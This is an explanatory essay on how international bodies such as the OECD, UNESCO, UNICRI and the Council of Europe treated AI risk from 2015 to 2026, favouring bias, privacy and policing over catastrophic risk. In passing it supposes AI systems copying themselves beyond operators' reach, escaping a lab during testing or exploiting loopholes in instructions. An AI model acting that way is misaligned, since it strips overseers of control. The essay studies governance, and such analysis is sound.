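# Why international organizations treated AI as a source of near-term harms, and what changed

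## International organizations and the kinds of AI risk

International organizations began to write principles for artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of the 2010s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries that works on economic and social policy, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, began drafting a treaty. Their texts dealt mainly with bias, privacy, jobs, accountability and unequal development. They rarely mentioned that AI might kill large numbers of people or escape human control, although speakers had raised catastrophic risk from AI with UN delegates as early as October 2015. These risks did not start to reach the main agenda until 2022.

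Explaining the early emphasis on near-term harms and the later change requires looking at how international organizations work, especially who can propose a topic and who can delete a sentence from a text. It also requires careful wording, because officials and researchers use terms for AI risk loosely.

### The vocabulary of risk

Near-term harm is damage that current AI systems cause or could soon cause. For example, a hiring program might rank women below equally qualified men.

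Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of a country's power grid. Some companies have already changed their conduct because of this risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, describes how several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

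Existential risk is the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, since the survivors could rebuild.

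Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The term describes how a harm comes about, not how bad it is. For example, a program with access to cloud computing might copy itself onto servers its operators cannot find. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe case: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Their definition covers only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a much broader usage, in which a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control event. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition for catastrophic cases, but acknowledges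 in a footnote that even unrecoverable loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. This range of meanings makes diplomatic texts harder to interpret. A clause on "human oversight" may concern a runaway system or a faulty loan-scoring program, and the wording alone often does not make clear which.

The last two terms describe kinds of AI, not kinds of harm. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model in 2025 but no longer is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, such as a single system that could do tax law and chemistry as well as professionals do. Definitions of AGI also vary. Bengio and colleagues require a system to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while the OECD,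 describing its expert group on AI futures, refers to systems that could exceed human-level intelligence "across a broad spectrum of activities". Catastrophic risk does not depend on AGI, because a model that is mediocre at most things could still help a novice build a biological weapon.

### How soon and how large

People use "near-term" to mean limited in scale as well as close in time, and "long-term" to mean enormous as well as distant. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found four separate dimensions in the research literature's definitions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Some authors switched between these dimensions. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as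 those that arise only or mostly with much more advanced AI.

Once timing and scale come apart, combinations appear that the usual pair of labels hides. A biased hiring program is here now and harms a limited number of people at a time. A biological attack with AI assistance could come soon and be vast. Today's algorithms might also entrench inequalities that last for generations, a possibility Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting because the technology was near-term and the effect was not. (Harms both distant and small have attracted few advocates.)

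The confusion has sidetracked actual debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the exchange as less a disagreement about timelines than about whether work on the problem was important and tractable at the time, and survey forecasts have only limited bearing on that question.

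Experts disagree about whether the largest risks are the most remote. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some put severe dangers decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could threaten public safety within a few years. An official who sets catastrophic risk aside as "long-term" may therefore mean that it is far off, that the evidence is thin, or that its scale puts it outside the organization's remit, and each of these judgements needs a different explanation.

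### Who does what

Governments create international organizations by agreement and give them their powers. An organization's mandate is the set of purposes and subjects that its member states have authorised it to work on. Some mandates are much broader than others. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, while a specialised agency has a narrower field.

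At the OECD, a Council leads decision-making and oversees committees, where delegates from national governments review policy and propose solutions. The committees have working parties for particular subjects. The secretariat, the permanent staff, carries out the daily work and supplies the analysis that delegates discuss, and expert groups provide advice.

The advisers and staff have more influence than their lack of a vote suggests. The OECD's expert group on AI futures met for ninety minutes every six to eight weeks, and its co-chairs and the secretariat's AI team proposed the topics in advance. Delegates can reject what such a group produces, but they are less likely to notice topics that its organizers never proposed.

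### From proposal to adopted text

The OECD studied AI before proposing its AI principles. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organization held a technology foresight forum on AI in 2016 and an international conference in 2017, and its analysts mapped the technology's economic and social effects. This work gave the OECD its grounds for proposing a common standard and an early list of problems, including inequality, competition, changes in the labour market, and effects on democracy and human rights.

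In May 2018 the item joined the work programme, the agreed list of projects for staff and delegates, and the Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019. The committee asked the experts to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". Anyone who wanted to raise extinction or loss of control would have had to connect it to that purpose.

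The group, known as AIGO (a later OECD working party has the same initials), had more than fifty members from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee drew on the group's final document to draft a Recommendation and consulted other OECD bodies. Delegates approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019 and sent it to the Council, which adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May.

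The committee approved the text about a month after the experts' last meeting. Governments could still change wording in that time, but they probably had too little time to add a large subject that the experts had left out. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text, so whatever the OECD had omitted was likely to be missing there too. The OECD did not update its definition of an AI system until November 2023, and it made wider changes in May 2024.

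The OECD had followed much the same sequence for its 1980 privacy guidelines, with a seminar in 1974, a symposium in 1977 and then an expert group. The work on AI moved through these steps faster.

At the UN General Assembly, governments do the drafting for more of the process. The Assembly assigns each agenda item to its full session or to one of six Main Committees, and member states debate it and negotiate a draft resolution, often word by word. A sponsor then introduces the draft, and the members either act on it or postpone the decision for more talks. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, meaning that no state asks for a vote. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, since a government may dislike a paragraph and still let the text pass.

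### Recommendations, resolutions, declarations and treaties

The labels on international texts are less reliable than they look. With treaties as the main exception, the OECD's *Building understanding of the variety of international instruments* warns, organizations share no common definitions, so one word can cover texts with different legal effects. The usual meanings are these:

| Type of text | Usual legal force | Example on AI |
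|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Not binding, though members expect one another to try to carry it out | OECD, 2019; UNESCO, 2021 |
| Resolution | Not binding when the UN General Assembly adopts it; the Security Council can adopt binding ones | The General Assembly's creation of a scientific panel on AI, 2025 |
| Declaration | Usually not binding; sets out shared aims | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
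| Treaty | Binding on the states that consent to it | Council of Europe convention on AI |

A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to create legal rights and duties under international law. It may go by another name, such as convention or covenant. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to create such rights and duties, although the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty.

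Most of the AI texts from before 2023 are soft law, meaning agreed texts that are not binding. Soft law has weak effects on conduct. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) noted in *Global AI governance* that fewer than a quarter of the states behind UNESCO's 2021 recommendation had worked with the agency to implement its policy tools, and that the rest faced no repercussions.

At first sight, this makes the absence of catastrophic risk harder to explain, because naming a danger in a recommendation obliges nobody to act on it. Part of the explanation may be the United Nations' reasoning that when a resolution cannot compel governments, wide agreement on its wording is the best way to get them to act on it. By that reasoning, a contested sentence is a problem even in a text without legal effect, because it could jeopardize agreement on the rest.

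### Three ways a risk goes missing

A risk can be missing from a final text because nobody proposed it, or because somebody did and the drafters or governments dropped it. Negotiators may also have kept a sentence about the risk but removed most of the danger it described.

If a risk was never proposed, the agenda papers, submissions and early drafts will not mention it. The October 2015 briefing does not count as a proposal, because it told delegates about a danger without offering them language for a text. A risk that was proposed and then dropped shows up in an earlier draft or in participants' recollections.

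Weakening is the hardest to establish. The 2019 OECD principles ask that AI systems "not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, "or other adverse conditions". A reader in 2026 could take that last phrase to include loss of control. Only the earlier drafts could show whether the drafters had anything like this in mind, or had started from something stronger. Compromise does tend to weaken wording. According to PBS's *What is the UN General Assembly and what does it do*, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan presented a report in 2005 criticising the General Assembly for resolutions that reflected "the lowest common denominator" of opinion.

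The distinction limits what any one cause can explain. A consensus rule lets governments remove or dilute a proposed sentence, but it does not directly affect subjects that nobody raised. Narrow mandates and the choice of experts act earlier, by influencing what people think to propose. A consensus rule can also have an indirect effect at that stage, because someone who expects an objection may decide not to propose the sentence at all. In the written record, this looks the same as a lack of interest.

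### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

Roberts and colleagues, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), record many of the events up to 2023.

- 2014: Governments begin UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons.
- October 2015: Speakers put catastrophic risk from AI to UN delegates.
- May 2018: The OECD's digital policy committee agrees to form an expert group on AI principles.
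- 2019: The European Commission's 52-member expert group publishes its ethics guidelines.
- 22 May 2019: The OECD Council adopts its Recommendation on AI.
- November 2021: UNESCO's 193 member states adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2023: The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI starts work.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
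- May 2024: The OECD revises its Recommendation, with new wording on safety and misuse.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a 40-member scientific panel on AI.
- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish the second International AI Safety Report.

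## What the main AI texts said about risk, 2015 to 2022

Three intergovernmental texts shaped most international work on AI before ChatGPT: the OECD Recommendation of May 2019, the principles that G20 leaders welcomed a month later, and the UNESCO Recommendation of November 2021. None mentions human extinction, a catastrophe caused by AI, or AGI, but all three have clauses on safety, and UNESCO's also has several on human control. Whether governments left out the largest risks therefore depends partly on what those clauses mean.

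### Safety as product safety: the OECD and the G20

The OECD Recommendation is short. Its five principles for people who build or run AI cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. Its five recommendations for government policy cover subjects such as research funding and the labour market. Most of the named risks are in the preamble, where the OECD's members recognised that AI may affect societies unevenly. Their list covers the economic and democratic problems that the organization's analysts had already raised, together with privacy and digital security. These risks largely concern who gains, who loses and whose rights suffer. Nothing in the preamble suggests that "digital security" was meant to include attacks as large as one on a power grid, although the term could cover them.

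Governments acknowledged in one recital that the nature and implications of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee". The same recital then describes the trustworthiness of AI systems as a key factor in their "diffusion and adoption", whereas someone worried about catastrophe would have treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution. A later recital treats trustworthiness as something firms could compete on. The OECD's summary of its expert group's work also puts productivity gains first, followed by the "anxieties and ethical concerns" that AI was causing.

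Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks. They should also be robust, meaning that they keep working properly in bad conditions, including foreseeable misuse by users. The safety standard is modeled on consumer goods law. According to the OECD's guidance, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, existing laws in areas such as consumer protection already identify which safety risks are unreasonable, and governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI. The guidance gives cars and home appliances as examples of products that a security flaw can make unsafe.

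The 2019 principle proposed two remedies, traceability and risk management. Traceability means keeping records so that people can work out afterwards why a system behaved as it did. Such records are useful when a car brakes too late, because the manufacturer can find the fault and correct it in other cars, but much less useful after a harm that nobody can undo. Governments did not add a clause on overriding or shutting down a misbehaving system until 2024.

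The principle's wording still covers catastrophe. A chatbot that helps a novice make a pathogen poses an unreasonable safety risk through foreseeable misuse, and a government could have argued this in 2019. But the clause and its guidance gave people little reason to look for such cases. A developer could check its product against consumer law, test its digital security and report in good faith that it had followed the principle, without considering the worst possible outcome.

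The G20's version changed the content little, but it brought in countries outside the OECD, including China, India and Russia. After June 2019, most of the world's large economies had a common reference in a list of concerns drawn up by a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

### UNESCO's longer list

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021 and the agency published the next year, has 141 paragraphs and sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Lack of space might explain what is missing from the OECD text, but it cannot explain much of what is missing from UNESCO's.

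Governments used the text to address the gender wage gap, endangered languages, toy robots, the carbon footprint of AI systems, Indigenous peoples' control of their data and the use of AI by judges. The preamble's main list of concerns starts with bias, followed by discrimination, inequality, digital divides, exclusion and threats to cultural, social and biological diversity. It then lists dignity, democracy, animal welfare and the environment. A second list, in the section on scope, adds employment, health care, education, the media, policing and "dual use", a term for technology with both civilian and military uses.

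The Recommendation presents large disasters as problems that AI could help with. UNESCO's members encouraged the use of AI for disaster resilience, predicting climate-related problems and mitigating disease outbreaks. The word "existential" occurs only in a sentence that describes ecosystems as an "existential necessity" for humanity and other living beings.

UNESCO's safety clause defines safety risks as "unwanted harms", which is broad enough to include human extinction, and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". It calls for both to be prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life. But the remedy is narrow. UNESCO expects safe and secure AI to come from privacy-protective ways of giving developers access to data, so that they can train and test their models better. Better data would help a diagnostic program that performs badly on darker skin, but it would do little about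 a capable system that somebody uses to attack a hospital's network, or one that competently pursues a goal its developers never intended.

UNESCO's paragraph on ceding control concerns control that people delegate by choice, though it can be misread as being about control that they cannot regain. UNESCO's members wrote that people might sometimes rely on AI for reasons of efficacy, but that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". They added that AI systems should not, as a rule, make life and death decisions. In another paragraph, they reserved the final determination for a human where the effects of a decision are irreversible or hard to reverse. The paragraph on ceding control is meant to settle who answers for the result. In the paragraph before it, UNESCO's members asked governments to ensure that they can always trace responsibility to a person or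 an existing legal entity. A hospital, for instance, could not escape blame for a wrong diagnosis by pointing to its software.

UNESCO's members did look beyond the near term. They wrote that AI might eventually unsettle people's belief that their own experience and agency are special, with effects on their autonomy, dignity and understanding of themselves. This concern shows why Prunkl and Whittlestone separated the timing of an effect from its severity, because it is distant and perhaps profound but does not involve deaths.

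Several of the Recommendation's provisions could appear almost unchanged in a text on catastrophic risk. One paragraph calls on governments and multilateral organizations to lead on AI safety and security, and to develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". It also calls on governments and businesses to keep supporting research into potential safety and security risks. The Recommendation calls for testing before release, but only for systems that may threaten human rights. The two uses of AI it rules out by name are social scoring and mass surveillance. Governments were thus willing to set limits and ask for evidence in advance for the harms they had listed.

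UNESCO's members followed the same pattern with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm does not justify delay in preventing it. They put the principle in the environment chapter of their 2021 text, in a paragraph that begins with AI methods that use a lot of data and energy. Under that paragraph, precaution should prevail if nobody can show that an application will have its intended effect or that its safeguards justify its use. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) later applied the principle to a different danger, human extinction from AI. It argued that the principle and the human right to life together mean that international law obliges states to reduce that risk.

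Druzin and colleagues also argue that the wider body of AI rules deals only with separate, limited risks such as consumer safety, discrimination and privacy. Their examples from the period include a 2017 report to the UN Human Rights Council on robots and the rights of older people, a 2018 UN report on privacy, and a 2018 Council of Europe study of algorithms and human rights. They describe these texts fairly, but their selection makes the pattern look more surprising than it is, because all three came from human rights bodies, which would be expected to write about human rights. Druzin also signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the article argues for regulation as well as describing what exists.

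### Counting mentions

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, examined how documents in the UN Digital Library discussed existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they counted, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. AI accounted for at most 30, since the remainder also covered existential risk in general and other dangers such as synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions. Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to such threats, and urged member states to press for action on them similar to that already under way on nuclear war and near-Earth objects such as asteroids.

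The total may be more revealing than the share, because ninety-seven mentions is very few for an archive of that size. The UN seldom discussed any existential risk other than nuclear war, which had occupied its disarmament diplomats since the 1940s. This weakens explanations that depend on something specific to AI, such as lobbying by technology companies or the association of runaway machines with science fiction. Supervolcanoes also got little attention, even though no industry lobbies over them and there is plenty of geological evidence for them.

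Boyd and Wilson measured attention to existential risk, not the content of AI policy, so their figures do not show what share of the UN's documents on AI raised extreme dangers.

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena sorted the contents of 84 AI ethics documents under eleven principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), grouped the contents of 36 documents into eight themes. Neither scheme has a heading for existential risk or AGI. This is good evidence that such risks were not a common theme, but little evidence of how often they were mentioned in passing. Both teams based their headings on what many documents shared, and they would probably have put a stray sentence about runaway AI under a broader heading, such as "non-maleficence" in the first study or "human control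 of technology" in the second.

### The Secretary-General's exception

The clearest exception to the pattern is the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), published that September, about ten weeks before UNESCO's members adopted their Recommendation. For the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, member states had asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges, and the report was his response. Its section on major risks uses language almost entirely missing from the AI texts.

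Guterres wrote that some global risks "are even existential". He argued that humanity had gained the power to cause its own extinction with nuclear weapons, and that advances in technology, climate change and the rise of diseases that spread from animals had since added other sources of extreme danger. He wanted a better definition of catastrophic and existential risks but thought governments should not wait for one before acting. Echoing the precautionary principle, he compared the cost of preparing with the cost of failure. He proposed that the UN give member states a report on global risks every five years and set up an Emergency Platform, a standing agreement to bring leaders and experts together automatically in a large enough crisis.

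People who already worked on these risks noticed the report at once. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, two writers posting as finm and ab (2021) told readers in the effective altruism movement that the UN report appeared to signal "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN". They also noted that it used the language of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a major moral priority.

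However, the section on major risks does not name AI. Guterres said the next extreme event might be a war, a pandemic, a nuclear event, a biological attack, a fast-moving environmental disaster or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He also allowed for a quite different kind of event, such as science or technology "gone awry". That last description is broad enough to include an AI system beyond human control, along with many other things.

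AI comes up a few pages earlier, in a passage on the internet, where Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. He suggested that the compact could promote regulation of AI to keep it in line with "shared global values". The other subjects he proposed were existing digital policy issues: connecting people who were still offline, preventing the fragmentation of the internet, giving people choices about their data, protecting human rights online, and accountability for discrimination and misleading content.

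Yet in the UN report's passage on trust, Guterres called the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine established facts "an existential risk to humanity". The report came out during the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials could see false claims about vaccines spreading every day. Few researchers would use the term "existential risk" so loosely, since societies can recover from a great deal of disinformation. But its use here shows that a general reluctance to describe technology in grave terms does not explain why the section on major risks left out AI.

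Unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, *Our Common Agenda* was the Secretary-General's own report to governments, which did not have to agree on its wording. It is therefore good evidence of what the head of the UN was willing to raise in 2021, but not of what 193 governments would have accepted.

AI later got its own entry in the *UN Global Risk Report*, which lists "AI and Frontier Tech" alongside biorisks, a new pandemic and a breakdown in cybersecurity. The list came from a 2024 UN survey of people in government, business, civil society and academia about which risks mattered most and which ones multilateral institutions were least prepared for.

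Officials below Guterres's level had views on these dangers too. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people involved in governing emerging technologies, including civil servants at the UN, the European Commission, the US Congress and the British government. Scepticism was one of four main themes in the interviews, along with realism, influence and governance outside government. The interviewees were answering questions about catastrophic risk, so the study does not show how often they would have raised it themselves. Still, the interviews make simple ignorance a less convincing explanation for what the adopted texts left out.

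### How well "a decade of near-term framing" fits

The phrase accurately describes the subjects governments chose for their AI standards, but it exaggerates how long those standards existed. There was no published intergovernmental standard on AI before May 2019. From 2015 to 2018, the organizations mostly held meetings and produced studies and reports. This work was more varied than the later standards, since speakers briefed UN delegates on catastrophic risk in October 2015 and diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons. The period in which governments adopted general AI standards that left out catastrophe is closer to four years than ten.

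"Near-term" is also slightly the wrong word, because these texts included some distant concerns. UNESCO's members considered how AI might change people's sense of themselves in the long term, and they listed the interests of future generations among their objectives. The OECD's members expected AI to transform societies increasingly in the future. The texts left out harm on an extreme scale and systems that people could no longer control, at any date. Officials' short time horizons alone do not easily explain this omission, because the same officials were writing about climate change and sustainable development, where the worst effects are decades away.

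The UN as a whole did not entirely ignore catastrophic risk after September 2021, but it barely connected that risk to AI. By that autumn, the UN system had a programme of work on AI, and Secretary-General Guterres was writing openly about existential risk. UNESCO's text dealt with AI through ethics and human rights. Guterres's report treated AI as part of the internet and discussed existential risk in another part, alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons.

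## How mandates turned AI into existing policy subjects

International organizations had no AI departments at first, so officials assigned the subject to units that already handled something similar. Such units tend to describe AI in terms of their own work, because the committees above them approve projects that fit an agreed remit. The approved description then guides the search for experts, and donors fund results they can use. This process can leave out catastrophic risk without anyone rejecting it.

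For the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), a working group of more than forty UN bodies surveyed AI rules and guidance. The group found that the texts varied in scope, and linked this to the "specific and intersectional mandates" of the bodies behind them. It saw this variety as something to build on, perhaps unsurprisingly, since its members were UN bodies themselves.

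### UNICRI: from existential risk to policing

The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) studies crime and trains officials. In 2015 it was also working on the dangers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials. UNICRI and the European Commission ran an EU-funded network in which more than fifty countries worked on managing these dangers, partly by writing national action plans. Georgia was the first country to adopt a plan with UNICRI's help. On 7 October 2015, Georgia's UN mission and UNICRI held a side event about such plans in New York. Side events run alongside the General Assembly's official sessions, and delegates don't negotiate or vote at them.

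According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. The AI briefing began almost two hours into the recording, with a talk by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. Tegmark wrote in *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015) that the organizers had invited him and Nick Bostrom to talk about "how to avoid AI risk". Bostrom spoke next and told delegates that "all the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", meaning that they come from human activity, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). He argued that people had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes but would introduce entirely new phenomena this century, and that most of the plausible threats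 involved technologies that did not exist yet. Gizmodo reported that the event also covered artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

UNICRI's account of the event does not mention either speaker, extinction or superintelligence, although Bostrom had described technologies that could themselves threaten humanity. It presents AI mainly as a familiar security problem. Terrorists who wanted to use CBRN materials might find autonomous systems valuable "as delivery mechanisms", and UNICRI would draw on its existing CBRN expertise in a new programme on AI and robotics.

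It was reasonable for UNICRI to link AI to CBRN terrorism. Biological weapons are now among the main catastrophic risks that AI developers test for, so a programme based on that link could have addressed some very large dangers early. It was much less suited to addressing loss of control, which does not require a terrorist or any other criminal.

For the next year, the AI programme worked mostly through UNICRI's existing contacts. Its staff spoke about AI at meetings of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 2015 and November 2016, and to a group of governments concerned with CBRN risks in December 2015. They returned to the General Assembly in October 2016 with a side event on CBRN risks and terrorism. Landon Downs of 1QBit, a quantum computing company, spoke there about emerging technologies, as Bostrom and Tegmark had the year before.

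Existential risk still came up in a presentation that the UNICRI adviser Irakli Beridze gave in The Hague on 28 November 2016. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze 2016), began with military robots and then gave examples of AI helping small farmers find markets and health officials predict disease outbreaks. He suggested that robots could inspect contaminated sites for chemical weapons inspectors. As examples of new risks, he cited a drone carrying radioactive material that had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and unexplained drone flights over French nuclear facilities. The next slide was headed "An Existential Risk?" and was followed by the international legal framework.

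In February 2017, UNICRI and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies also covered the long-term issues of AI and the future of humanity in a two-day workshop for journalists and security professionals. UNICRI's *Risks and Benefits associated with Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017) lists this as one of eight topics, with others including cybersecurity, quantum computing and the state of journalism about robots. Kyle Scott, from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, was one of the speakers.

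UNICRI's news report on the workshop, *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017), gave more space to a different view. It quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who said that the danger lay in how people applied AI, not in its development. Sharkey warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons and hoped that workshops like this one would keep journalists from writing about "terminators". According to the proceedings, *The Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, he also said that such technology was starting to spread into law enforcement, citing a riot-control drone armed with pepper spray.

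By then UNICRI was setting up a permanent centre. Its director, Cindy Smith, had announced the plan in September 2016, and UNICRI said the centre would aim to better understand the "risk-benefit duality" of AI and robotics, which was broad enough to let it study almost anything. In September 2017 UNICRI signed an agreement with the Netherlands to open the centre in The Hague, with support from the city and the Dutch foreign ministry. According to Intelligent Automation Network's *Imagining a global security framework for artificial intelligence*, Beridze told the newspaper *De Telegraaf* that UNICRI did not want to argue for "a ban or a brake on technologies" and would explore how they could serve the UN's development goals. In the same article, the philosopher Huw Price warned that future AI systems would be extremely good at doing exactly what people told them to do and would find any loophole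 in their instructions. Price was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which appears to be one of the partners UNICRI listed at the time. UNICRI therefore still had contacts who could have helped it work on loss of control.

The centre turned to policing instead. An early description, UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, explains that there was "no dedicated international discussion" of AI from a law enforcement and national security perspective. A crime institute was well placed to fill that gap. In July 2018 UNICRI and the international police organization INTERPOL held a meeting in Singapore, where, as INTERPOL and UNICRI (2019) reported, participants discussed good practices in policing, threats and the ethics of using AI. They planned a second meeting for the following year. When the centre formally launched in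 July 2019, UNICRI (2019) said that it would study AI "from the perspective of crime, justice and security". 1QBit, whose staff had spoken at the 2016 side event and the Cambridge workshop, was now one of the centre's funders. According to GFCE's *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)*, UNICRI and INTERPOL later produced guides to responsible AI for police forces with European Union funding.

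UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists eight priority areas for the centre, including deepfakes, facial recognition, online child sexual abuse, cyberattacks and the use of AI in courts and prisons. None of the eight concerns long-term or existential risk. The closest is the possible malicious use of AI by criminals and terrorists, which could include engineering a pathogen. The list would not cover an AI system that escaped its operators' control if no crime was involved.

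UNICRI's mandate explains what the programme ended up working on better than it explains when the focus changed. UNICRI was a crime and justice institute when it invited Bostrom, and it was still one when the long-term theme disappeared. In between, the programme acquired an office, regular funders and a partner in INTERPOL. In the programme's first two years, UNICRI mostly organized talks and could easily add a session on the future of humanity. A permanent centre needed products that somebody would use. Police forces could use training and guidance on facial recognition, but no comparable group of officials was asking UNICRI for work on superintelligence.

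### Remits that came before the experts

In 2018, the OECD's digital economy committee asked for principles to foster "trust in and adoption of AI", which made some risks easier to discuss than others. Biased hiring software and leaks of personal data fit the request well, because they make people reluctant to use AI and developers can reduce them while adoption continues. Loss of control was harder to fit in, because a group that took it seriously might have recommended slower development or less use of the most capable systems, which would have conflicted with the goal of adoption.

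The work was also part of Going Digital, the OECD's project on the digital economy. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, describes a planned AI observatory as a pillar of the project's second phase. According to the same account, national delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most members of the expert group, and the OECD invited a handful of others. This gave unions and business a standing route into the group, while researchers on existential risk, who had no advisory committee, depended on a government to nominate them or the secretariat to invite them.

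The unions' priorities were mostly about work. TUAC wanted collective bargaining, help for workers whose jobs changed, checks for bias and attention to health and safety at work. It also asked for a "human-in-command" requirement, along with a right to explanation and a demand that nobody "humanise" robots or AI. Its proposal to make simulation and validation systems obligatory when developers test AI would also be useful against larger dangers than workplace harms.

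The Council of Europe had even less reason to begin with a general question about what AI might do, because its main work is on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. European governments founded it in 1949. When they set up a committee in 2019 to consider a legal framework for AI, they told it to base the framework on the organization's standards in those three areas. The resulting treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature in September 2024. Its aim, under Article 1, is to make activities throughout the life of AI systems "fully consistent" with all three.

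This aim is broad. A court that used a biased program to decide on bail could violate the right to a fair trial, and a campaign of fabricated videos could damage an election. A catastrophe would also violate the right to life, which is the basis of Druzin and colleagues' argument about extinction. The convention even requires governments to consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

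The limits in Article 3 are more of a problem for catastrophic risk. The convention does not cover national defence, which the Council of Europe's founding statute also excludes. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is generally exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters little for a bail program, because the harm begins when a court uses the program. A frontier model could be dangerous earlier, for example if it copied itself out of a laboratory during testing. A government might argue that the testing exception covers such a case, but the convention has no specific rule for it.

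According to its first paragraph, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation addresses ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", and the section on scope lists the agency's central fields as education, science, culture, and communication and information. This explains why a text on AI discusses endangered languages and the media at such length. The mandate also helps explain the focus on ethics, since UNESCO had already produced declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005.

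Yet UNESCO's members did not keep strictly to the organization's fields. The Recommendation's eleven policy areas include economy and labour, and health and social well-being, although the UN has separate agencies for labour and health. Since governments stretched UNESCO's mandate for subjects that mattered to them, the mandate alone cannot explain why they did not also stretch it to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

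### The ITU and the problem of referral

Staff at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, began running AI for Good, a series of summits and projects on useful applications of AI, in 2017. Member states did not adopt a resolution specifically on AI until their 2022 conference in Bucharest. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* describes it as the agency's first resolution on AI.

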